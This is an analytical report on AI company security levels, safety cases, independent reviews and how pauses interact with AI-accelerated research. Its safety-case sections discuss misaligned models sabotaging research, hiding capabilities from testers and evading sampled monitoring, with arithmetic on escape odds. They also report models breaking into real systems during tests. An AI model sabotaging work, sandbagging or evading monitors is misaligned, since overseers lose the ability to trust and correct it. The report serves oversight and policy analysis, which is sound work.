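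Experts also disagree about what each level requires. Some experts RAND interviewed thought its SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree by years about when a company had reached SL4.

### What takes longest

Secure chips may take the longest to build. At SL4, RAND wants companies to build critical protections into hardware, because states may know about software flaws years before the public does. For SL5, the *SL5 Standard* calls for AI chips that keep their memory private even from the computer they are installed in, encrypt their links to other chips, and resist tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for some of these protections.

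Manufacturers have to add such features before they finalise a chip's design. A company that asks for them once the chip is on sale must wait for a later generation. It could instead limit its existing chips to operations it has verified can't leak data, even when combined, but this would make its software more complicated.

Secure data centres also take years to plan and build. Under the *SL5 Standard*, they need shielding against radio signals, double-door entrances that stop people following each other in, and no wireless devices. The shielding should be part of the original design as far as possible. Nevo recommends building small pilot sites first, because full-scale construction would cost tens of billions of dollars. The pilot sites could run models but not pretrain them.

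Isolating the weights probably harms research the most. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up 5 terabytes and the limit is 25 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy them. But the limit would also slow training across two data centres, which have to exchange large amounts of data repeatedly. The *SL5 Standard* says that training across several sites might become infeasible, and suggests, as a speculative alternative, carrying updates between them daily on encrypted drives.

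At SL5, staff also couldn't write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights. They would have to test the code and have it cryptographically signed before running it there. A researcher who can now change a line and try it immediately might have to wait for approval. The standard reduces this delay by letting AI models run experiments with unreviewed code in confined systems elsewhere on the isolated network.

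Some of RAND's experts thought companies could limit the flow of data without seriously affecting legitimate work, while others expected severe harm. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or infeasible.

A company can reduce the number of people with access faster than it can establish that the rest are trustworthy. The *SL5 Standard* requires at least two vetted people present in the most secure areas, and they must escort anyone without the same clearance. But private companies can't investigate their staff as thoroughly as governments can, so they may need classified contracts or new laws, and they can't control how long those take.

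The first draft of the standard has no measures designed specifically for misaligned models, although many of its defences against states would also help against them. A company that implemented the whole draft might still have work to do before its own AI agents could safely do most of its research.

Replacing or checking software from outside suppliers could also take a long time. For SL5, RAND suggests using only software that a company has developed itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source. *Implications of the AI security gap* says a list of all the software used by researchers at a leading AI company would probably be longer than the article itself.

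Training data needs checking too, because attackers can plant material in it that makes a model misbehave later. The *SL5 Standard* requires companies to quarantine outside data until they have screened it, but says existing screening can't reliably stop sophisticated attackers. Better screening depends on research breakthroughs, so nobody can reliably predict when it will be ready.

Hiring may also be slow. For SL4, RAND calls for a security team that can find previously unknown software flaws and has dealt with intelligence agencies. Few people are likely to have that experience, and other AI companies would be trying to hire them too.

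AI can shorten some of this work. Anthropic compared its automated search for jailbreaks with the best submissions from outside testers of its biological weapons safeguards. The automated search matched or beat the human submissions in all 24 comparisons. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outside programme had taken weeks to months.

The slowest task determines when the whole project finishes. Suppose better software takes six months, vetting takes nine and data-centre changes take eighteen. A company that does all three at once needs eighteen months, even if it uses AI to write the software in three months.

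### How secure are the companies now?

The May 2025 talk *Security* estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but noted that companies don't publish this information. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also puts most of them at SL2 or SL3.

These estimates may be out of date. OpenAI tightened its security considerably in August 2026, but it hasn't said which of RAND's levels it has reached. Anthropic describes its models as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it can't guarantee a specific level of protection against future attackers. Google DeepMind says its actual security may often exceed the Level 2+ it recommends for dangers such as hacking.

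Google may be able to reach SL4 sooner than the others, because it designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. Anthropic is now building data centres too, so it could include the slower physical measures from the start.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic publishes more about its schedule than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap gives target dates, and its *Previous goals* records what happened to goals it has completed or changed. The table shows the main goals for security, monitoring and alignment as of 19 October 2026.

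| Goal | Target date | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two by 2 April |
| List what extreme security would need, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security |
| Build a prototype that verifies which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Completed |
| Assess models' alignment and check training data against the constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
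| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Keep and analyse records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
| Investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | In progress |
| Complete most of a list of major security improvements | 1 July 2027 | In progress, with goals added in October |

Anthropic has met several of these dates, so it is acting on the roadmap. It has made the most progress on software and testing. The delayed goal was for extreme security, which is closest to what SL4 and SL5 would require.

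Anthropic postponed that goal by four and a half months so staff could work on its broader list of security improvements. It said in May that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". By October, it had built prototype isolated environments and was planning to run some models in isolation soon. This is progress, but isolating systems that only run models is easier than isolating all of the company's research.

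Anthropic's largest security project is also due late, in July 2027, almost eight months after the company declared its research automation threshold met on 10 November 2026. Anthropic had thought models might plausibly reach the threshold "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then. If models improved at twice the old pace, they would improve as much in those eight months as they used to in sixteen.

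Outsiders can't easily tell how close Anthropic is to finishing because it redacts parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. Its target is a "strong majority" of the list, so it could meet that target without completing some of the hardest items. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere.

### When does waiting become a pause?

A missing safeguard causes a pause only if the company's duty covers training or internal use, the safeguard is unfinished when the duty is triggered, and the company may not use a substitute in the meantime.

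If all three hold, the pause lasts as long as the lead time minus the company's head start. For example, if SL4 takes eighteen months and the company started work a year before the trigger, it has to pause for six months. If it started eighteen months before, it doesn't have to pause.

Under the current policies, the conditions give these results:

| Policy | Does it cover training or internal use? | Is the safeguard unfinished? | Can something else replace it? |
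|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only in two cases that depend on competitors | Probably, if the standard is SL4 | Yes, another strong argument that risk is contained |
| OpenAI, High | Security controls are required, but no halt | No, Astra should already have the controls | Not relevant |
| OpenAI, Critical | Yes | Yes, the standard isn't written | Perhaps, if specifying the safeguards is enough |
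| Google DeepMind | Yes, for security | Possibly | Yes, the company can judge lower security adequate |

Even in the two cases where Anthropic must delay, the security it needs depends on the strongest potential attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. If the major states joined such a regime, a company could make the argument with weaker security, and the pause would be shorter.

Even a duty that covers internal use may not delay it if the company can grant temporary permission instead. Until October, Anthropic aimed to assess the alignment of new internal models, but it said the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" let staff use a model temporarily before the assessment was finished. Researchers usually wouldn't have to wait for the assessment, though it could still uncover a problem.

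OpenAI's halt clause comes closest to causing a pause, but the pause's length would depend on a standard that the company hasn't written. The halt could last a year or more if OpenAI required itself to meet a standard as demanding as SL4 before resuming, but it might last a few weeks if the standard called for controls like those it added in August. OpenAI would be losing research time while it chose the standard, so it would have a strong incentive to pick the one it could meet sooner.

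Google DeepMind's security condition would require it to pause only if it had fallen behind its competitors or decided that the whole industry's security was inadequate.

### Would a strict SL4 rule stop development for a year?

Suppose a rule prohibited a company from training or using any model past a research automation threshold until an independent auditor confirmed SL4. If the rule had applied to Anthropic on 10 November 2026, it would probably have had to stop until at least July 2027, when its main security project is due. It would have to wait longer if that project fell short of SL4.

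A company probably can't reach SL4 just by reassigning software engineers, because it may have to change how its data centres are set up. RAND's list for SL4 includes hardware limits on data leaving the system, specialised hardware for every external connection, audited code on devices, and four independent layers of security. It also includes confidential computing, which protects the weights while a chip is using them. In 2024, RAND considered this technology not yet ready for production.

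Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's policy rewrite, also doubted that the company could protect its model weights from states within two years without something like a pause. Given his view and Anthropic's fourteen-month schedule for a less clearly defined goal, a strict rule would quite likely mean a stop of a year or more.

A company might shorten the stop by securing a small site first. Nevo suggests that pilot facilities could provide emergency housing for models that turn out, after training, to need SL5. The same approach could work for SL4. Researchers could then use the model on a limited number of chips but couldn't train a successor there, so the development loop would slow rather than stop.

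The main objection to a strict rule is that nobody would enforce it. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before having to meet it, and removed its ASL-4 requirement before any model triggered it. The longer a pause would last, the more a company has to gain by rewriting the rule, concluding that its model is below the threshold, or persuading an auditor that SL3 is enough.

A shorter required pause could therefore delay a company longer on average, because the company is more likely to follow the rule. As an illustration, if a company has a 10% chance of following a rule that requires an eighteen-month pause, the expected delay is 1.8 months. If it has an 80% chance of following a rule that requires a three-month pause, the expected delay is 2.4 months.

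The objection is strongest against voluntary policies, which companies can change themselves. A company can't by itself rewrite a law or an agreement with its competitors, though a government that feared falling behind another country might still waive it. Another weakness of the objection is that the threat of a delay gives a company a strong reason to start building safeguards early, as with ASL-3.

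### Why early preparation removes the delay

Companies don't have enough reason to prepare on their own because, as Nevo points out, they bear only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with their models, and they fall behind if they spend heavily on security while competitors don't. Nevo therefore wants the US government to help develop the tools for SL5 now, so that companies or agencies can use them quickly if needed. Developing the tools doesn't by itself slow AI progress, which Nevo counts as an advantage.

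The SL5 Task Force has the same aim. According to the *SL5 Standard*, a prepared company should be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. *Lisa Thiergart*, the Institute for Security and Technology's profile of the task force's senior director, gives a shorter target of one to three months. If the project succeeds, the wait will fall from years to six months at most, and a company that activates SL5 before the trigger won't have to wait at all.

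This is clearly better for security. The weights are protected when a model first becomes worth stealing, and the company has less reason to weaken the rule because it can readily comply. But governments and outside researchers who expected a missing safeguard to give them a year to respond would get much less time.

Security measures could still slow research after they are in place. If new restrictions reduced research speed by a quarter, a generation of models that used to take twenty weeks would take almost twenty-seven. This delay would recur with every generation, even if companies prepared early, but security engineers are trying to minimize it. The task force wants SL5 to be compatible with fast innovation, and Anthropic's work on isolated environments has mostly consisted of testing how much they would reduce productivity.

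## Does a safety case slow development?

A safety case can slow development if a company has to approve it before staff use a model. Google DeepMind has such a rule for automated research, but Gemini 4 Argon was below the levels that trigger it. Anthropic has published several detailed arguments that its models are safe enough, but it published each one when the models were already in use. There is no public evidence that any of these arguments blocked or delayed a model.

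### What the argument has to show

A model that does AI research could sabotage it. For example, it might deliberately do poor work on safety experiments, hide flaws in code, or plant material in its successor's training data. A company can argue that the model couldn't do this unnoticed, that it isn't inclined to, or that monitoring would catch it before it did serious harm.

Arguing that a model lacks the ability is easiest when the model is weak. In its policy, Anthropic expects early safety cases to be fairly simple and rely heavily on what models can't do. As models improve, it expects developers to add other evidence, such as restrictions on what AI can reach inside the company, code review, monitoring, and tests of whether models tend to deceive people.

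Combining arguments helps most when they fail independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned and a 10% chance that monitoring would miss its sabotage. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of undetected sabotage. But if the model is better at hiding than its testers believe, both estimates are too low, because the same skill helps it pass alignment tests and evade monitors. If the true figures are 10% and 50%, the risk is 5%, fifty times the original estimate.

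### Anthropic's argument in August 2026

Before Anthropic dropped its requirement for an affirmative case, it wrote a similar report for practice. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible". A report on Claude Opus 4.6 and two company-wide Risk Reports followed in 2026.

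In the second Risk Report, which runs to 186 pages, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". These are the main steps in its argument, with the main doubt about each:

| Claim | Main support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't do much covertly | Tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions | A model could hide its ability during tests |
| Models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in most situations | Experience with earlier models, and alignment tests | A model may recognise the tests |
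| Severe misalignment limited to certain situations would do little expected harm | Mostly past experience | Testers may never create those situations |
| Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe | A harmful plan would give monitors many chances to catch it | Monitoring has gaps |

The first claim is the weakest step because so much depends on it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert abilities. The evidence against such abilities is that current models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing the right moments to misbehave. But a model that was good at these things might also hide that from its testers.

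Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and warns that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. OpenAI's Astra, for example, could solve much longer maths problems than its predecessor without writing down any reasoning. A similar jump at Anthropic could undermine the first claim before the next Risk Report is due.

The argument about monitoring depends on how much Anthropic checks. Suppose a model has to take ten harmful actions to carry out a plan, and the monitor detects every harmful action it checks. If the monitor checks a random 25% of actions, which was roughly its coverage of common coding agents in the summer, the model has a 6% chance of escaping notice (0.75^10). If it checks 0.2%, as it did for other internal traffic in which models used tools, the chance is 98%. A model that could tell when it wasn't being checked would be even more likely to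 escape notice.

Anthropic has also missed serious misbehaviour in its own records. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic found three of these incidents when it searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident until August, so it didn't know about it when it published its February report on sabotage by Opus 4.6.

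After that, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so the incidents aren't evidence of deliberate sabotage. But they show that months can pass before Anthropic notices a model has done something harmful.

Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic considered enough ways for things to go wrong. Anthropic examined eight, including a model copying itself out of the company and a model undermining safety research, and he argues that ruling out those eight does little to rule out others. He cites the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. He thinks the damage they did was mostly incidental, while Anthropic's analysis focuses on intentional harm.

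### METR's review

METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

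METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

METR had already agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. METR also found Anthropic's evidence for the February 2026 conclusion about automated research inadequate. It accepted the conclusion anyway because its own later tests suggested Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

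This kind of reassurance gets weaker with each generation of models, and it may fail when a company most needs it. A model that has crossed a research automation threshold is by definition very capable, though it could still be bad at deception, since running good experiments and hiding sabotage are different skills. Once a company can no longer show that its model is bad at deception, its safety case has to rest on alignment and monitoring, the parts METR found least convincing.

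Anthropic would then need much better evidence to justify the same "low" rating, as its own recommendations for the industry acknowledge.

### Who needs approval first?

| Company | Before staff use a model for research | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal review, but no approved Risk Report | A published risk analysis at release if the model is significantly more capable |
| OpenAI | No safety case clearly required for High self-improvement | A review of safeguards, where a threshold requires them |
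| Google DeepMind | An approved safety case, at the research levels | The same |

OpenAI did require Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use, but the reason was its hacking ability. Anthropic can meet its rule at release by including an analysis in the system card, so it doesn't have to wait for the next Risk Report. The 30-day deadline applies to riskier unreleased models.

Risk Reports come too late to control when staff first use a model, because they appear only every three to six months and can describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication. The August report covered models as of 15 July. If Anthropic released a model on 16 July and didn't consider it significantly more capable than earlier ones, it could wait seven months, until mid-February 2027, to cover it in a report.

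Anthropic can't avoid the faster deadlines indefinitely by making many small improvements. It has to compare each model with those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, so small improvements eventually add up to a significant one. But the company itself decides what counts as significant.

The August report dealt with at least four models more capable than any in the February report: Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and two that Anthropic didn't plan to release. That is about one every six weeks. A 30-day external review would fit between two models if it started immediately, but METR's reviews have usually taken longer to appear:

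| Anthropic's report | Published | METR's review published |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4 and 4.1 | 28 October 2025, five months after Opus 4's release | The same day |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | 12 March |
| First Risk Report | February 2026 | 8 May, on automated research |
| Second Risk Report | 14 August 2026 | 20 October, on misalignment; 5 November, on automated research |

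These gaps don't mean that METR missed deadlines. The 30 days start when a reviewer receives the report, and external review is required only in some cases. Some of the time also went into improving the reports. METR (2026) reviewed both the original report on Opus 4.6 and a revised version that it received on 3 March.

Thorough reviews may need more than 30 days. For its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had access to internal data and staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. When METR published the assessment, the models in the August report were at least sixteen weeks old. Anthropic's newest released model in November was Mythos 5.2, which neither Risk Report covers.

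METR (2026) considers regular company-wide assessments more promising than assessing one model when it is released. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* tried this approach with AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Company-wide assessments cover internal models that a release test would miss. But to delay a particular model, a company would still need a rule that staff can't use it until the assessment is finished.

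### Have safety cases slowed anything?

Model 2, one of the two unreleased models, is the closest to an example. But Anthropic built it for internal use, and Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for not releasing it, including that it may be too specialised, too dangerous or too useful to competitors. Anthropic's researchers could still use it, so keeping it from customers didn't slow the development loop.

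Opus 4.6 was already in use when METR found the evidence in the February Risk Report inadequate. Anthropic's policy didn't require it to withdraw the model, and METR still thought the report's conclusion was right.

Incidents have had a clearer effect on training, and an incident such as a break-in is harder to dispute than a gap in a long argument. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after models misbehaved.

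Safety cases could still slow research indirectly. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it promises either to keep its practices consistent with the description or to report noteworthy changes. So if its argument relies on people reviewing AI-written code, it has a reason to keep those reviewers even when waiting for them slows research. The effect is probably small, because Anthropic can change the practice as long as it reports the change. However, it also promises to make a strong attempt to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase risk.

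### Will an honest safety case become impossible?

A company that requires a safety case has to stop if nobody can honestly argue that its model is safe. This could make safety cases stricter than thresholds based on particular tests, because the company would have to stop whenever it was too uncertain, even if no test had shown the model was dangerous.

Cotra's account suggests that this point may be close. She writes that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to do well on alignment tests without making them safer. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

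But the same uncertainty makes it easier to write a weak case. Cotra finds companies' claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. Anthropic can move its rating from "very low" to "low", and perhaps later to "moderate", without having to stop, because its policy doesn't specify a rating that would require it to.

Anthropic could report that the risk was high and still continue development. It has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. It would then have to justify continuing, in some cases to its Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind would have to keep staff from using the model for research, but only if it judged the risk unacceptable.

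There is already some evidence that companies present their results favorably. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it left out how close the company was to the threshold.

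Outsiders can't easily correct problems like this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's critical reviews are evidence that it can disagree publicly, but they don't give it the power to stop a model.

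Mowshowitz expects a company to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects a company to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's response to Astra partly fits the second prediction, since OpenAI restricted the model before confirming that it was Critical.

A company is therefore more likely to relax its standard than to be forced to stop, at least while it judges its own safety case. The danger from a misaligned research model may not be obvious, because a model that is good at sabotage would leave little evidence of it. A company could make it harder to relax the standard by deciding in advance which findings would end internal use, and by letting an outside body judge whether it had met that standard. Cotra wants companies to publish much more of their evidence, so that other scientists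 can check the conclusions and eventually develop industry-wide standards.

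## How much time does a delay buy when AI speeds up research?

A delay postpones a company's next dangerous model by the length of the delay multiplied by the share of development it stops. If a company pauses half of its AI research for two weeks, the model arrives about a week later, whether research is running at its old pace or four times faster. But faster research leaves less time before the model arrives, so a short delay does little to help the company finish a safeguard that takes a year to build.

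### A simple model of delay

This model is only an illustration. Suppose the next dangerous level of capability is G months away at the baseline pace, the pace of research before AI sped it up. If AI makes research s times as fast, that level arrives after G/s months. For example, if G is 12 and s is 4, it arrives after 3 months.

If the company starts a delay of D months that stops a share p of the loop, research continues at 1 − p times its previous speed. In those D months, the company makes only the progress it would otherwise have made in (1 − p)D months, so everything afterwards happens pD months later. The level therefore arrives after G/s + pD months. For example, if the company pauses half the loop for half a month, the level arrives after 3.25 months instead of 3.

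The speed multiplier affects only the G/s term. The pause adds a quarter of a month at any speed, which lengthens a three-month wait by 8% and a twelve-month wait by 2%.

p is the share of progress lost, which can differ a lot from the share of staff or chips that stop working. If researchers lose access to a model and fall back to the baseline pace, p is 1 − 1/s. That is a half if the model had doubled their speed and three quarters if it had quadrupled it. For OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026, p was probably well below a half, since the company ran a record number of experiments per researcher that month.

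For a rule that only protects stored weights or only postpones release, p is close to zero, so the rule buys almost no time.

Monitoring slows research for as long as it runs. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI's monitoring overhead of about 20% leaves 83% of inference compute for research (1 ÷ 1.2). If research speed varies with the square root of inference compute, it falls to 91% of its previous level. Three months of research then take 3.29 months, about nine days longer. At the baseline pace, the same overhead would add five weeks to the twelve months. Monitoring therefore buys less time as research speeds up, unlike a pause of fixed length.

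The square root is an assumption. It allows for researchers working in parallel duplicating some of each other's work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also includes. But the true exponent could be much higher than a half. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use 1.4 for research labour, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If inference compute stood in for all research labour, that exponent would raise the time lost to monitoring to almost four weeks.

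### When a safeguard takes a year

The formula fails if the work that continues closes the gap before the delay ends. If s = 4 and half the loop is stopped, research still runs at twice the baseline pace, so it reaches the level after six months even if the delay lasts longer.

This matters for slow safeguards such as SL4 security, which probably takes more than a year to reach from SL3. Suppose a company starts a 12-month security project when the next dangerous level is 12 months of baseline progress away:

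| Speed multiplier | Baseline progress during the project | Next level arrives, without a delay | Share of the loop to stop all year so that security is ready in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | After 12 months | None |
| 2 | 24 months | After 6 months | Half |
| 5 | 60 months | After 2.4 months | Four fifths |

At five times the baseline pace, stopping half the loop gives the company only 4.8 months. It could instead stop the whole loop for 9.6 months and run at full speed for the rest of the year. Either way, its research can average no more than the baseline pace until the project is finished, so it gives up everything it would have gained from AI that year.

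A rule could also limit progress directly, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how much capabilities can increase in a given period. A limit that held research to twice the baseline pace would keep the next level at least six months away, even if AI could make research ten times as fast.

### If research keeps accelerating

A development loop that uses its own output would not run at a constant speed. But as long as its speed depends only on how good the company's models are, a company that stops part of the loop goes through the same stages more slowly and still loses pD months. The speedup only shortens the time the company would have taken without a delay.

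Chan and colleagues estimate how much shorter the delay could get after AI fully automates AI research. Their calculation depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because better software adds automated researchers faster than new ideas get harder to find, and slows down if r is below 1. Central estimates of r from historical data range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of research.

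Using averages across those areas, they calculate that each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

On these figures, a company would need about ten months to make the first 12 months of baseline progress, under five months for the next 12, and a little over two for the 12 after that. If it paused for six months at the beginning, each stage would start six months later but take the same amount of time. A pause is therefore most useful for work that people can finish before the fast stages begin.

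The estimates of r are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values below 1. Computing power also grew quickly during the years the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from extra chips. But most estimates leave out improvements companies make after pretraining, so the true value could be higher.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress can already keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

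- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when models improve
- how much models improve when algorithms do

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. Based on existing data, the effect of research effort on algorithms is about 1, and the effect of algorithms on models is about 6.5. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of model ability, therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

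The actual productivity gain per point seems to have been about 9% or less. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude models had gained 16 points since the company launched its coding agent in early 2025. Sixteen gains of 9% compound to about a factor of four. Engineers probably overestimate their own gains, so the true gain per point is probably lower. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the effect of the newest models.

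This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' calculation, which begins after full automation. Before then, AI can make research several times faster, but the speedup would level off unless the company added people or computing power.

Even the current multiplier is hard to measure. METR found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had more than one plausible interpretation. If G is 12 months, the range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks means the next level is between four and eleven months away.

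### Do chips and experiments limit the speed?

Automated researchers need computing power to run their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that better software alone could cause runaway progress. At some point, a company might need more chips to speed up its research any further.

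In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, labour is a good substitute, so AI progress could accelerate without many more chips. In the other, experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs and labour can hardly replace computing power, so a company could add a million automated researchers and gain little.

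The data don't show which model is right. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. But researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and automated researchers might find ways to make better ones.

More chips wouldn't remove every limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A million automated researchers are also useful only if they can divide up the work and learn from each other's results. They should coordinate much better than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share their logs and code. Trammell therefore expects a large jump in progress when AI takes over research, but says further progress may depend on how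 quickly coordination methods improve. If they improve slowly enough, automation would make research faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A training run can take three months or more, so in the example with s = 4, companies would have time for only one before the next level. They can shorten the process by making training more efficient or by improving a model they already have. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that self-improvement may fizzle out if companies can't produce good enough feedback and tests quickly enough.

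These limits would lengthen response time even if no company delayed its work, and they affect how much time a particular delay adds. If computing power is the main limit, a company that stops its largest experiments stops much of the loop, even while its agents keep writing code. If labour can replace computing power, researchers can partly make up for the missing runs with many smaller ones, and losing access to their best model would slow them more. OpenAI held back its largest run in August but let smaller ones continue, so its pause gained more time if computing power is the main limit than if labour can replace it.

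### Catching up after a pause

In the model so far, a company never recovers the progress it misses. The usual objection to a pause is that ideas and chips accumulate during it, and the company uses them all at once when it ends.

Suppose a company stops the whole loop for three months at s = 4, so the next level should arrive after six months instead of three. If its researchers keep working on ideas during the pause and recover half of the missed progress as soon as it ends, the level arrives after 4.5 months. In general, if the company recovers a share c of the missed progress, the delay buys pD(1 − c) months. Progress after the pause is also more sudden. The level arrives 1.5 months after the restart instead of three, so a government that waited for the restart to begin preparing would have half as long.

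Chips probably contribute less to this than ideas do. A company can't save unused computing time for later, although new chips keep arriving during a pause. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. A company whose capacity grew that fast would have 1.8 times as much after a six-month pause. Under the square-root assumption, its research would then be about 35% faster, and the pause would still buy more than five of the six months.

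Researchers can store ideas more easily, but they still have to test them. If experiments are the main limit, a long list of untested ideas won't help the company catch up quickly.

OpenAI may be a real example of catching up. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power in 2026. This could explain much of the sevenfold acceleration in its pretraining loss. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim it is definitely true. Six months at seven times the old rate equals three and a half years at the old rate, so two years of stored research would be enough only if the old rate was unusually low, which it may well have been if pretraining had stalled.

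Catching up is a particular problem for limits on pretraining. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies stop at agreed levels of pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

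Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without better pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's warning that companies could use a delay to find better ways to train. Anthropic could do the same during its own six-week delay to pretraining, although it is also moving staff away from work on capabilities.

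How many ideas a company saves up for its next AI model depends on what it does during the pause. *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) argues that stopping self-improvement would free resources for fields such as biology and materials science. Researchers who moved to those fields would save up fewer ideas for the next model.

Leaving competitors aside, a company that pauses shouldn't reach the next level sooner than if it had kept going, because without the pause it would have had the same chips and at least as many ideas. But it may move faster once it restarts. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* examines this risk with a deliberately simple model, in which the peak speed of progress depends on the size of the unused stocks of chips and ideas and how quickly developers use them up. So a pause can postpone a dangerous AI model and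 still leave people less time to react once progress resumes.

### Faster safety research

Each month of delay is worth more if AI also speeds up safety research. Suppose safety researchers could once count on 12 months before the next dangerous level, and faster AI research has cut this to three. How much they can still get done depends on their own speed multiplier:

| Speed of safety research | Safety work done in 3 months, at the old pace | Extra time needed to do 12 months' worth |
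|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 months | 9 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 3 months |
| Four times as fast | 12 months | None |

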